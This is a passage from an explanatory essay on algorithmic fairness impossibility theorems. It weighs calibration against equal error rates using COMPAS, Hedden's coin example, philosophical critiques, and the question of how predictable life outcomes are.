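The other reason is that places are limited. Bell and colleagues found that shorter lists often made the three criteria easier to meet, which they attribute to a well-calibrated classifier having a higher PPV when it selects fewer people. But a short list can also pass the test despite a large difference between groups. Suppose a list includes 5% of one group's positives and 20% of the other's. The false negative rates are 95% and 80%, a ratio of 1.19, which is within tolerance even though positives in the second group are four times as likely to be selected. This probably helps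 explain how the diabetes data passed for lists of 5% to 10% of patients, despite base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men.

### Which reading the numbers support

*On Fairness and Calibration* draws the opposite conclusion, that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible "even in an approximate sense, except in the most trivial of cases". Its theorem for the approximate case offers little support for this. The theorem shows that a classifier's error rates are at most a constant times the size of the violations. For base rates of 50% and 30%, the constant is 38,416, so the theorem rules nothing out unless the violations are smaller than about 0.003 percentage points. The paper says the bound is not meant to be tight.

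The accounting identity gives a better answer. If no gap in average scores or in calibration exceeds a given tolerance, the identity's weights bound the total, and therefore the mean squared error. The table shows this upper bound for two groups of equal size with an overall base rate of 40%. Giving everyone a score of 0.4 produces a mean squared error of 0.24, so a bound close to 0.24 rules out almost nothing.

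| Largest gap allowed | Base rates of 50% and 30% | Base rates of 45% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.047 | 0.096 |
| 5 points | 0.118 | 0.239 |
| 10 points | 0.235 | No limit |

When groups are equal in size, the criteria conflict little once the tolerance reaches half the gap in base rates. At smaller tolerances, the required accuracy rises quickly. With base rates of 50% and 30%, keeping every fairness gap within 5 points requires a score with at most half the error of giving everyone the same score. Few predictions of human behaviour are likely to be that accurate. A score that meets this requirement can still have larger gaps.

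By the same reasoning, any tool whose labels were as informative overall as those of COMPAS on ProPublica's data would have a gap between groups of at least 8 points in at least one of four measures, namely the PPV, the rearrest rate of people rated low risk, the FPR and the FNR. Bell and colleagues are right that the criteria can often hold roughly, especially when base rates differ by less than 10 points, so the blanket claim that this is impossible is wrong. But for COMPAS, the case that started the dispute, keeping the gaps in all four measures within 5 points would have required better predictions.

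### Calibration with one error rate equalised

One way to relax the requirements is to drop one of the criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues left open the question of when a score can satisfy calibration within groups and just one of the two balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* gives a method that starts with a calibrated score for each group, then makes the better-served group's score worse by replacing the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because the people who receive the base rate are a random sample of the group.

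Suppose the base rates are again 50% and 30%, and a fairly accurate calibrated score gives negatives an average of 0.25 in group A and 0.15 in group B. Calibration then fixes the averages for positives at 0.75 and 0.65. To raise the average for group B's negatives to 0.25, the method has to withhold the scores of two-thirds of the group. The average for group B's positives then falls to 0.42, so the gap among positives grows from 10 points to 33. Equalising this one error rate raises the mean squared error from 0.115 to 0.15 and overall unfairness, as the identity measures it, from 0.024 to 0.031, an increase of about 30%.

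The method can also fail. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in a group that group's base rate, so no calibrated score can give group B's negatives an average above 0.30. In the invented population, group A's negatives average 0.38, which group B cannot match. The paper reports the same problem in the COMPAS data, where the average scores of Black and white non-reoffenders could not be equalised. In a dataset on income, equalising the false negative rates of men and women was possible but widened the gap in false positive rates. The method did little harm only in a dataset on heart disease. The aim there was to equalise a weighted sum of the two error rates across age groups, and the original scores already came close.

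*On Fairness and Calibration* itself criticizes the method for harming one group without helping the other, and for choosing at random whose information to ignore. The paper proves that, if the original scores cannot be improved, no other calibrated solution has lower error rates, so a fairer way of choosing whose scores to degrade would not reduce the overall loss.

### A calibrated score and a separate decision

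*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* relaxes the demand differently, by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates. Decisions are made by applying the same cutoff to everyone's score. The paper proves that some calibrated score can produce a given classifier's decisions whenever, in each group, the share of positives is at least the cutoff among flagged people and below it among unflagged people.

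For example, with the classifier that has 30% error rates in both groups, 70% of flagged people and 30% of unflagged people in group A are positive. In group B, the figures are 50% and about 16%. If each person's score is the figure for their group and whether they were flagged, the scores are calibrated within groups. A single cutoff of 40% then flags the same people as before, so the error rates are still equal.

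This doesn't contradict the theorem for risk scores, because the scores remain unbalanced. Positives average 0.58 in group A and 0.40 in group B, and the total is still about 0.041. But the imbalance no longer affects the decision. Whether this is a solution depends on whether the complaint about unequal errors is about scores or about what happens to people. In the COMPAS dispute, the complaint was mostly about the higher-risk label, which suggests that equalising decisions would answer much of it. With a cutoff of 0.54, the paper's modified COMPAS scores were calibrated for both races and gave equal error rates.

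The paper also simulated a lender that approves only people with at least about a 90% chance of paying their bills. With the most accurate scores, 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education would get a loan, compared with 66.1% of those with less. The modified scores made both figures 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Removing sensitive features from the data, a common alternative, lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the lender's loss by 14%.

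The method has drawbacks. It involves some randomisation in adjusting the scores, leaves the PPVs unequal, and depends on knowing the cutoff in advance. In the example above, a decision-maker who used a cutoff of 0.6 instead of 0.4 would flag half of group A and nobody in group B. A version in the paper works for a range of cutoffs, but it makes the scores less accurate and is possible in fewer cases.

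## Whether fairness requires both criteria

The impossibility theorems create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both calibration and error-rate balance. Robert Long points out in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that talk of a "fairness tradeoff" assumes that both measures capture something important. He adds that philosophers had not examined this assumption.

What the theorems imply also depends on how strictly fairness requires each criterion. If each criterion is one consideration among several rather than a necessary condition, some unfairness is unavoidable, but the best available predictor may still be fair enough to use. If violating a criterion is only evidence of unfairness, the theorems do not establish that any predictor is unfair.

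### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, checks which criteria a seemingly perfectly fair predictor violates. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, which varies between coins. A second random draw sends people to room A or B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

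Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
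| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The two rooms have the same base rate but differ in all ten rows below it, each of which corresponds to a proposed criterion of fairness. They differ because most of the coins in room A are easy to call, while those in room B are close to even. Of the eleven criteria Hedden examines, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, since the predictor violates them all without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

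Predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, is one of the ten that Hedden argues fairness does not require. If he is right, fairness requires neither of the two criteria that conflict in Chouldechova's theorem.

One objection is that predictions about coins can't be unfair because nothing depends on them. Hedden replies that one could attach payoffs to the predictions without creating any unfairness between the rooms. He adds that if using a prediction creates unfairness, it is more natural to blame the decision based on it than the prediction itself.

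The example also relies on luck. If 40 people with these coins were split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of this exact division would be about one in 138 billion. That does not invalidate the example, because a counterexample only has to be possible, and smaller differences between the rooms would be common. But real groups do not differ in risk by luck, and Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room assignment, involves a history of oppression and influences people's features and behaviour. The example therefore refutes the claim that the ten criteria are necessary for every kind of group, but it is less clear that it does so for races or sexes in particular.

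Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that there can be good reason to modify a fair predictor if its use harms a disadvantaged group. But he thinks it is often better to change something other than the predictor. A congestion charge takes a larger share of income from poor drivers than from rich ones, but a city may do better to cut taxes for low earners than to complicate the charge. Similarly, a court could keep a calibrated score and change the thresholds it uses for decisions.

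### Predictions from other people's data

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label and a defendant's risk score come from different kinds of evidence. You can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to measure their risk, so tools such as COMPAS rely on the records of other defendants.

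Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference is moral as well as practical. One insurer might set a driver's premium using only her own driving record, while another uses the accident records of people who resemble her. The second insurer charges her for what other people did, which seems to conflict with her right to be treated as an individual. They regard such predictions as wrong unless justified, and suggest that a justification might require the harm from errors to be proportionate across groups, which equal error rates could achieve.

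This objection allows that fairness might require error-rate balance but does not show that it does, as Viganò and colleagues accept. Everyone scored using other people's data has the same complaint, so it does not explain why error rates should be equal between groups. Hedden gives a second version of his example that seems to answer the objection. In it, the people scored by any calibrated algorithm for predicting reoffending, including one built from other people's records, are randomly assigned to two rooms. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

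A history of injustice seems a better reason to distinguish races from rooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a similar view from Lazar and Stone, who argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. On this view, background injustice can give us reasons to care about unequal performance that we would not have in the case of people in rooms.

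### The case against calibration

The main argument for calibration is that, without it, the same score is evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group. Hedden thinks this amounts to treating people differently because of their group. He accepts that calibration can require a predictor to use group membership, and he would give up blindness to groups before he gave up calibration. For example, if the coins had no labels, and we knew only that those in room A had a 10% chance of heads and those in room B a 30% chance, the only calibrated method would be to score people by room.

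In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) denies that calibration makes scores "mean the same thing", because each person belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, representing a probability of 80%, to people in eight equally large groups defined by race, age and sex. Among people with this score, the outcome occurs for 80% of each race and 80% of each age group, but for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. It occurs for 70% of white women aged 20, such as Emily, so her score could mean 80%, 67.5% or 70%.

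Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these figures the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution. Calibration by race shows what Emily's score means only if race is the right group to use. Hu adds that anyone who could identify the right group for each person could look up the probability directly and would not need calibration's assurance.

COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that they are not calibrated by sex. Among Broward County defendants with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this problem.

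Hu also argues, correctly, that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, since one can always define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. But nobody can identify such a group in advance. If the algorithm in her example gave each of the eight groups its own rate, Emily would score 0.7, and the scores would be calibrated for every combination of race, age and sex without being perfect. Multicalibration applies this idea to large collections of groups. Emily also has other traits, so this would reduce the reference class problem but not eliminate it.

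Hu's argument shows that calibration by race alone guarantees an individual very little. It does not show that miscalibration by race is harmless, and she leaves open that calibration might have another justification. The argument also does not strengthen the case for equal error rates, since she argues that the same problem affects any group statistic meant to establish fairness to individuals.

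Calibration also permits deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, which is illegal in American banking. The example shows that calibration is not enough for fairness, though it could still be necessary.

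Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that fairness requires calibration in some contexts but not in others. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which in the cases they discuss depends on whether a practice leaves one group worse off than another.

In the first case, a website tells people how likely they are to enjoy a film. A film is worth 1 to a viewer who enjoys it and −1 to one who does not, so it is worth watching only if the probability of enjoying it is above 0.5. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a user with accurate scores gains 0.25 per film on average. Ann gets accurate scores, but Bob, like other men, gets uncalibrated ones and makes worse choices. Equal error rates would not guarantee equal benefits, because watching a film with a 10% chance of being enjoyed loses the viewer 0.8 on average, while watching one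 with a 40% chance loses only 0.2.

In the other case, a judge decides whether to release prisoners, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If error rates are the same for men and women, men and women who would not reoffend face the same expected harm, even if the "high risk" label implies a different probability of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz conclude that fairness does not require calibration in this case.

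Neither case is as clear as it first seems. Bob's problem is poor information, which calibration does not fix. If the website gave every film a score of 0.5 for men, the scores would be calibrated but would not help Bob. In the judge's case, the underlying scores are calibrated, but the label is not, because the judge uses different thresholds for men and women. The case therefore counts more against predictive parity for the label than against calibration of the scores.

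The claim of equal harm also depends on who is included in the average. With base rates of 50% and 30% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, 15% of everyone in the first group would wrongly stay in prison, compared with 21% in the second. Still, Loi and Heitz are probably right that the harm done by a miscalibrated score depends on who uses it and for what. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* uses the example of hiring to reach a similar conclusion, arguing that people there do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

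### The case for equal error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues, in work that Loi and Heitz discuss, that equal predictive accuracy is mainly about what an official should believe, not what the official should do. A court that sets a threshold has to decide how many wrongful detentions it will accept to prevent one wrongful release. Fairness requires it to weigh those errors the same way for Black and white defendants. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs by race, the court may be applying a double standard. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate among Black defendants but about half the false negative rate among white defendants.

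According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman treats a difference in this ratio between groups only as a sign of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. In the invented population of 1,000 defendants, the ratio is 2.25 in group A and 0.16 in group B, even though everyone faces the same threshold and equal scores carry equal risks. Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly treat unequal ratios as provisional evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about each group.

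David Gray Grant makes the stronger claim that fairness requires equalized odds. The encyclopedia describes one of his concerns as "evidentiary unfairness". People from disadvantaged groups tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a prosperous neighbourhood. A poor person who would repay a loan therefore has a harder time proving it than a rich person who would also repay. This explains why unequal error rates are troubling even when the predictor makes the best possible use of its data. It is less obvious that the remedy must be exactly equal error rates, since the underlying problem is a lack of evidence about certain people.

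The consequences of an error also matter. The encyclopedia notes that a higher false positive rate for Black prisoners seems unfair if a positive prediction leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. Error-rate balance is therefore more plausible as a requirement on a decision in a particular setting of use than on a predictor. (The encyclopedia's definition of the false positive rate actually describes 1 − PPV.)

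### How error rates depend on the distribution of risk

The main objection to requiring equal error rates is that these rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, as well as on how officials treat its members. Suppose a court has the best risk estimates its records allow and detains everyone above a single threshold. A group's false positive rate is then the share of its non-reoffending members who are above the threshold. A group with more high-risk members will usually have a higher rate, even though everyone faces the same standard. This is called the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates include people far from the threshold, while discrimination concerns how officials treat people close to it.

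Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with the Broward County data, in which 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. They suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25% for everyone. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (They give these two figures in the opposite order, but their conclusion that the white threshold becomes too strict is consistent only with the order used here.) The court would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk while releasing Black defendants with a 30% risk. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would also suffer more crime.

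Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that unequal false positive rates need not mean that a tool has worse information about one group. They compared the groups by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. When they discarded information about Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

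A group's false positive rate can even fall because the group is treated worse. Suppose a court detains 30 of the 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend. Police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offences, which brings in 50 more low-risk defendants, none of whom would reoffend. The court releases all 50, and the false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%.

These examples strongly support the claim that unequal error rates do not prove a double standard. They are a weaker answer to complaints about the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the distribution of estimated risk depends partly on which features the predictor uses, and their redlining example shows how a bank can exploit this. Any bias in the arrest records also carries over into the estimates. Lazar and Stone propose testing whether developers could improve predictions for a disadvantaged group, not whether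 error rates are equal, so their proposal avoids much of the objection.

In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that common fairness definitions typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another policy would do better on every goal under consideration. That is a reason not to impose the definitions as strict rules, but an auditor could still use them to look for problems.

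### Two attempts to revise the criteria

Benjamin Eva rejects calibration in favour of base rate tracking, which compares only each group's average score with its base rate. His example, as Hu presents it, is an algorithm that gives drivers a risk of 5% if they have good credit and 10% if they have bad credit. The true accident rate is 3.75% for young drivers whatever their credit, while for old drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. The scores are not calibrated by age, but if the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers both have an average score of 7.5% and an accident rate of 3.75%. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both ages.

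Hu replies that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a young driver with a higher risk. That seems right if fairness is owed to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions Eva's further claim that it is unfair to treat groups with different risks as equally risky. Most people consider it fair that airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers pose more risk than others.

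Base rate tracking would not remove the conflict, since Stewart, Eva and colleagues proved that it is also incompatible with the two balance conditions. Still, Hedden's coin example cannot show that fairness requires calibration rather than something weaker, such as base rate tracking. The coin predictor satisfies base rate tracking, because the average score in each room equals the base rate of 0.5, and it also satisfies every other condition that calibration implies.

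Fabian Beigang keeps both predictive parity and equalized odds but changes the groups they apply to. According to the encyclopedia, he proposes comparing matched pairs of people who are alike except for a trait such as race. If matching makes the base rates equal, the theorems no longer prevent both criteria from holding.

The difficulty is deciding what to match. If the redlining bank's auditors match applicants by neighbourhood as well as income and credit history, each pair gets the same score and the bank passes. If they leave out neighbourhood, a Black applicant may get a worse score than an equally creditworthy white applicant, and the test can detect the discrimination. Some philosophers argue that income and neighbourhood partly make up race as a social category, in which case no pair could differ in race alone.

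### What the theorems imply on each view

The theorems are equally true on all these views, but their moral consequences differ.

| View | Consequence when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Fairness requires both criteria | Every imperfect predictor is unfair |
| Fairness requires calibration only | A fair predictor will generally have unequal errors |
| The requirement depends on the setting of use | There is a dilemma only where one setting requires both |
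| A violation is evidence of unfairness | Every imperfect predictor shows some such evidence |
| The criteria apply to matched groups | There is no conflict if matching equalises the base rates |

The first view is hard to defend as a general claim, because the coin example and the Broward County thresholds both give good reasons to deny that fairness always requires equal error rates. That does not make Hedden's view correct, because the argument that fairness always requires calibration is also incomplete. The third view seems the most plausible, although Loi and Heitz's two cases only partly support it.

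If violating a criterion is only evidence of unfairness, the theorems weaken that evidence. When every imperfect predictor must violate at least one criterion, an auditor learns very little from finding a violation. The size of the violation is more informative. For COMPAS, base rates seem to account for most of the gap in false positive rates, so the part that needs another explanation is fairly small. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that auditors should be examining such statistics at all, arguing that they have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

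Hellman's distinction between belief and action suggests that some apparent dilemmas are avoidable, because fairness could require scores to be calibrated and decisions to have balanced error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can sometimes satisfy both requirements. A court that used it would still have to defend the loss of accuracy, and the theorems don't establish whether meeting both requirements justifies that loss.

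## What the theorems assume about the model and the population

The rates that the fairness criteria compare depend on three facts about each person: their score, their outcome and their group. *Classification* treats the criteria as properties of the joint distribution of these variables, meaning the share of the population with each combination of values. If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations, and their shares determine which criteria hold. The proofs use only this distribution, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about how the outcomes, records or group memberships arose.

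The joint distribution is like a table with a row for each person and columns for outcome, group and score. The setting of use (the task, outcome, population and groups) determines the rows and the first two columns, and the predictor supplies the scores. A general-purpose model without a setting of use has no such table, so it neither meets nor violates the criteria. Once someone uses it to score people in a particular setting, the theorems apply to it as they do to COMPAS.

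The proofs need less from each element than an auditor does.

| Element | What the proofs need | What gives the criteria their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | A score for each person, from any source | The scores come from the system actually in use |
| Population | Some collection of people | They resemble the people the system will score |
| Behaviour | Base rates that differ after people respond to the rule | The prediction does not itself change the outcome |
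| Outcome | A yes-or-no label for each person | The label records what the decision-maker cares about |
| Groups | A division in which base rates differ | The division matters morally, and someone knows who belongs where |

### The predictor

In the proofs, the predictor is everything that goes into producing a score or decision. For a language model, that includes the prompt, the model version and any threshold applied to its answer. Changing any of these creates a new predictor with its own rates. A model that answers differently when asked twice about the same person is a randomised predictor, which Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also covers.

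*Classification* shows how much the choice of thresholds can matter even when the credit scores stay the same, using Federal Reserve data on the scores of about 174,000 Americans. In its example, a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If the lender sets a threshold for each racial group to maximise its profit, creditworthy Asian applicants are twice as likely to get a loan as creditworthy Black applicants. If it sets thresholds that give every group the same approval rate, Black applicants who would fall seriously behind on their payments are more than three times as likely to get a loan as Asian applicants who would.

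An audit that combines results from several predictors can hide unequal error rates in each one. Suppose a company replaces its model halfway through the year. The old version has a false positive rate of 30% in group A and 10% in group B, and the new one has the reverse. If each version scores half the people in each group, the combined rate is 20% in both groups. The theorems apply to each version and to the two combined, but an audit of one version provides little evidence about the next.

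### The population

The theorems apply to whichever people the predictor scores, even if nobody has data on them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that their scorer knows the true share of positives for every record. They point out that this assumption makes the result stronger, because a scorer who has to estimate these shares faces the same limits. The theorems therefore apply even when a developer does not know who will use a model.

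But the developer cannot say which criteria the model will violate, or by how much. The earlier classifier, with error rates of 30% in both groups, had PPVs of 70% and 50% when the base rates were 50% and 30%. With base rates of 20% and 10%, the same error rates would give PPVs of about 37% and 21%.

Collecting data helps only if there is enough of it. Suppose the true false positive rate is 30% in both groups, and an auditor finds 100 people in each group with a negative outcome. Chance alone will often make the measured rates differ by 6 percentage points or more.

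### People who respond to the rule

*Classification* points out that the usual mathematical setup assumes predictions cannot influence outcomes. This is often false. Suppose a college flags 100 students, 70 of whom would drop out without help, and extra teaching keeps 40 of those 70 enrolled. The recorded PPV will be 30% instead of 70%. The theorems still apply to the recorded counts, but the PPV now reflects the teaching as well as the prediction.

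In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty model people who know the decision rule and respond to it. Each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying a tax. Complying has a private cost, which is negative for people who would rather comply anyway. An algorithm receives an imperfect signal of what each person did and makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. The stakes are the value of a favourable decision.

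A positive outcome here is compliance, so complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from the FPR to the TPR. A person complies if:

cost ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose cost of complying is below a cutoff that depends on the stakes, so an institution can change the base rate by changing the stakes. Penn and Patty's method first equalises the error rates across groups by randomising some decisions, then sets the stakes so that the same share of each group complies. Since the error rates and base rates are equal, the PPVs are equal too.

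The table shows three of their examples, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. Costs follow a normal distribution in each group.

| Mean cost (standard deviation), A and B | Compliance with nothing at stake, A and B | Stakes that equalise compliance | Resulting compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | 0 for A, 2.5 for B | 50% |
| 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | 5 for both | 84% |
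| 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | −5 for both | 16% |

When costs are higher throughout group B, equal stakes always leave it with a lower base rate. To equalize the base rates, the institution has to make the same decision worth more to group B's members than to group A's. When group A's costs are more spread out, equal stakes can equalize the base rates, but the stakes may have to be negative, which rewards people for not complying. Penn and Patty prove that predictive parity and error-rate balance can hold with equal stakes, and without discouraging compliance, if and only if, for some cutoff of zero or more, the same share of each group has costs below it.

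This does not contradict the theorems, because the method makes the base rates equal, which is one of their exceptions. It also applies only to behaviour that people have not yet chosen, so Penn and Patty exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses. A defendant's future conduct might qualify, but defendants would have to understand how the tool works. Unless the costs happened to align, the court would also have to attach different consequences to the same label depending on race.

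### Arrests and offences

In their criminal justice example, Kleinberg and colleagues define the positive class as people who are arrested again within a fixed period. The proofs hold whether the positive class is defined by arrests or by offences, but the same tool can be judged fair under one definition and unfair under the other.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group commit an offence. A tool flags 280 of the offenders and 120 of the 600 non-offenders in each group. The police arrest 75% of offenders in group A and 50% in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them, and arrest nobody else.

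| | Measured by offences, A and B | Measured by arrests, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% and 40% | 30% and 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% and 20% | 27.1% and 32.5% |
| False negative rate | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% and 70% | 52.5% and 35% |

The tool treats the groups identically, but an auditor with only the arrest data would conclude that it is too harsh on group B. A score calibrated to arrests would appear to correct this by averaging 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B, although the groups offend equally often. Policing could also hide a conflict. If 40% of one group and 30% of another offend, but the police arrest only three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and all of those in the second, the recorded base rate is 30% in both.

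Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness caused by mismeasured outcomes. *Classification* argues that equalising error rates for an inadequate outcome "does no good", and that if people cannot agree on an adequate one, it may be right to stop using machine learning for the task. In that case, stopping seems better than choosing a different group criterion, since every criterion that uses the outcome has the same problem.

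### Groups that nobody has recorded

A group's false positive rate is undefined until someone specifies who belongs to the group. The choice of groups can also change the result, as in Hu's example from the previous section, where the scores were calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. The theorems also apply to more than two groups, and *Classification* notes that several attributes can be combined into one, with a separate group for each combination of, for example, race and sex.

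The theorems still apply when nobody has recorded which groups people belong to, because the groups still have error rates even if an auditor cannot calculate them. Benger and Ligett proved in 2025 that when the data do not fully reveal group membership, even full sufficiency alone may be impossible. Suppose everyone has the same record, but 40% of group A and 20% of group B have a positive outcome. A scorer who sees only the record cannot tell the groups apart, so any given score will mean a 40% risk in group A and a 20% risk in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a person's group adds no information about the outcome once the scorer knows their record.

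### Outcomes with more than two values

The theorems concern outcomes that either happen or do not. Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a number. In their example, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scorer knows only whether a person's outcome is above 0.5. The scorer gives everyone in the lower half 0.25 and everyone in the upper half 0.75, the average outcome in each half. Group A makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, so its average outcome is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for group B.

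For a numerical outcome, calibration means that people with score s have an average outcome of s. The score is calibrated in both groups because, within each half, a person's group is unrelated to their outcome. Balance holds because everyone with the same outcome gets the same score. The score is still imperfect, because people with outcomes of 0.01 and 0.49 both score 0.25.

The example is closer to perfect prediction than it looks, because the groups differ only in how many of their members are in the upper half, and the score identifies those people without error. Elzayn and Goldin's general conditions for such cases have a similar implication, since they require a person's features to reveal exactly what share of the people with that person's outcome belong to group A.

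The conflict returns if the scorer's information contains modest errors. Suppose it puts one person in ten in the wrong half. The scores calibrated on the whole population become 0.3 and 0.7. Balance still holds, but people who score 0.3 have an average outcome of 0.50 in group A and 0.26 in group B. *Classification* proves a related result: separation and sufficiency conflict whenever base rates differ and every combination of group, score and outcome occurs, even if the outcome has more than two values. In Elzayn and Goldin's example, many combinations never occur, such as a score of 0.25 with an outcome of 0.9.

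Turning the number back into a yes-or-no outcome also restores the conflict. Suppose a decision-maker cares only whether the outcome exceeds 0.8 and flags everyone in the upper half. The PPV is 40% and the FNR is zero in both groups, but the FPR is 84% in group A and 6% in group B.

Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns for numerical outcomes under two conditions, provided the score is calibrated for the population as a whole:

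- As the outcome rises, group A's share of the people with that outcome either never falls or never rises.
- The average scores of people with two different outcomes never differ by more than the outcomes themselves.

The original example violates the second condition, because people with outcomes of 0.49 and 0.51 have scores that are 0.5 apart. When the condition holds, a person's outcome minus the average score for that outcome never falls as outcomes rise. If group A's share also moves in only one direction, errors in one part of the range cannot cancel errors in another. The criteria can then all hold only if group membership is unrelated to the outcome or the score is perfect. Yes-or-no outcomes always meet both conditions.

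### Whether better models could predict perfectly

A more capable model could escape the theorems through the exception for perfect prediction only if the records it receives determine the outcome.

Greater accuracy still reduces the total unfairness in Elzayn and Goldin's identity. R², a common measure of accuracy, is the fraction by which a model reduces the mean squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. For a yes-or-no outcome, an R² of 0.5 halves the total. On ProPublica's counts, the higher-risk label from COMPAS has an R² of about 0.09.

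Recent evidence suggests that most life outcomes are hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used surveys of American children and their families from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Only nine outcomes reached an R² of 0.5, and seven of those were physical characteristics such as height. The median improvement over a single-feature regression was 0.01.

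Those results come from only about 2,100 families, so a larger dataset might do better, but a lack of data does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some teams trained models on government records covering about 4 million people. The best of these models identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its positive predictions were correct. Training on more than about 100,000 people brought little improvement. A model trained on a much smaller survey, which asked people whether they planned to have children, identified 66% of those who had a child, and 91% of its positive predictions were correct.

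Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated people whose intentions were fully known, leaving only conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure uncertain. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the PPV and the TPR and equals 1 for perfect prediction. For people like those in the survey, the best possible F1 was between about 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The best actual model scored 0.76. Better biological data might make some of the simulated chance events predictable, but the simulation also leaves out chance events in people's health, work and relationships.

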